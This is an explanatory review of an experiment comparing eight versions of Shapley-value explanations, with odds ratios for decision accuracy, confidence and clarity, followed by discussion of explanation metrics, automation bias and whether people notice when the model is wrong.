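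### An experiment with eight versions of Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether Shapley values improve people's decisions, and whether it matters how an analyst represents absent features. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, two with different fixed baselines and one for each of the other six kinds of substitute values described in the section on absence. They trained a logistic regression and a model made of many decision trees on each of five data sets, which covered health risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit, incomes and card fraud.

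Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although 28 reported moderate or high knowledge of machine learning. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and the feature values. Most cases also came with an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewers didn't know which version they were seeing. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

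The table's results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance of being right to 60%. The first two columns compare each version with giving no explanation. The last column compares each version's clarity with the average for all explained cases.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
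|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed the accuracy of decisions. None made people reliably faster, and a baseline of zeros increased the typical review time by 16%. The professional analysts were faster than the others on typical cases, but not measurably more accurate.

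However, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. For someone who gets 70% of cases right without an explanation, the paper's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 80% with the joint-marginal version and about 55% to 72% with the marginal version. The results rule out a dramatic improvement from any version, but a company that reviews thousands of payments a day would care about a gain of five percentage points.

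All eight estimates for confidence, however, are above 1, which indicates an increase. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that the conditional version, the search counterfactual version and the baseline of averages substantially inflate confidence. They conclude that explanations risk encouraging automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For the marginal version, which the most common SHAP software computes, the estimated increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. The warning therefore applies less clearly to ordinary SHAP plots than to some of the alternatives.

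Higher confidence is also not always harmful. If people are right 80% of the time but feel unsure, becoming more confident brings their confidence closer to their accuracy. To demonstrate automation bias, the researchers would have to show that people follow the model's wrong predictions more often when they see explanations. They measured average accuracy and average confidence, so automation bias is a reasonable worry, but their results don't establish it.

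The study's technical results strengthen the worry. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions instead of calculating them for each case. Of the networks' top three features, 90% matched those from a long Kernel SHAP calculation for the baseline of zeros, but only 72% did for the conditional version and 63% for the search counterfactual version. The last two versions had the least accurate attributions and the largest increases in people's confidence. Eight versions are too few to establish a pattern, but confidence evidently didn't depend on the attributions being accurate.

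The experiment is also relevant to the theory that people want contrastive explanations. The search counterfactual and filtered conditional versions both compare a case with inputs chosen for their outcome or score. Neither improved decisions, and participants found the filtered conditional version confusing. But the screen looked the same for every version, and participants didn't know which one they had. A contrastive explanation is unlikely to help people who don't know what the contrast is, so a fairer test would tell them, for example with the label "compared with approved payments".

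### Metrics and clarity

Developers often compare explanation methods using automatic metrics, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such metrics predict what people think of an explanation. Some metrics measure how the model's certainty changes as features are removed or restored in order of importance. Others measure how much attributions change when the input changes slightly, or how concentrated they are on a few features.

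None of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence. The baseline of zeros scored best when the program removed important features first, and the filtered conditional version scored best when the program restored them. Participants rated these two versions the most confusing, so a developer who chose by either metric would have picked a version that users disliked.

The metrics can still be useful. They are meant to measure faithfulness to the model, and a faithful account of a complicated model may well be confusing. The researchers themselves recommend the metrics for debugging. The analysis used them to predict only clarity and confidence, so it doesn't show whether explanations with better scores lead to better decisions.

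People were less confident when the attributions were concentrated on a few features. This result is more surprising, because Miller's finding that people select one or two causes might suggest the opposite. The screen always showed four bars, so a concentrated explanation may have looked like one or two long bars beside some nearly empty ones. People may also take an explanation's length as a sign of quality. Bove and colleagues cite research in which people found longer explanations more plausible, and other studies in which having an explanation increased trust regardless of its quality.

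### Noticing when the model is wrong

An analyst adds most value by accepting good predictions and overruling bad ones. In the experiment with eight versions, the odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the error in the model's score grew (odds ratio 0.19). People may have followed the score when it was wrong, or the model's largest errors may occur in cases that also mislead people. The odds ratio alone doesn't separate these two causes.

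Kumar and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that address the question more directly. Weerts and co-authors (2019) found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors (2018) studied models that people could inspect directly. Participants who saw a clear model with few features predicted its output better, but they didn't follow it more when doing so would have helped. Seeing inside the model also made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.
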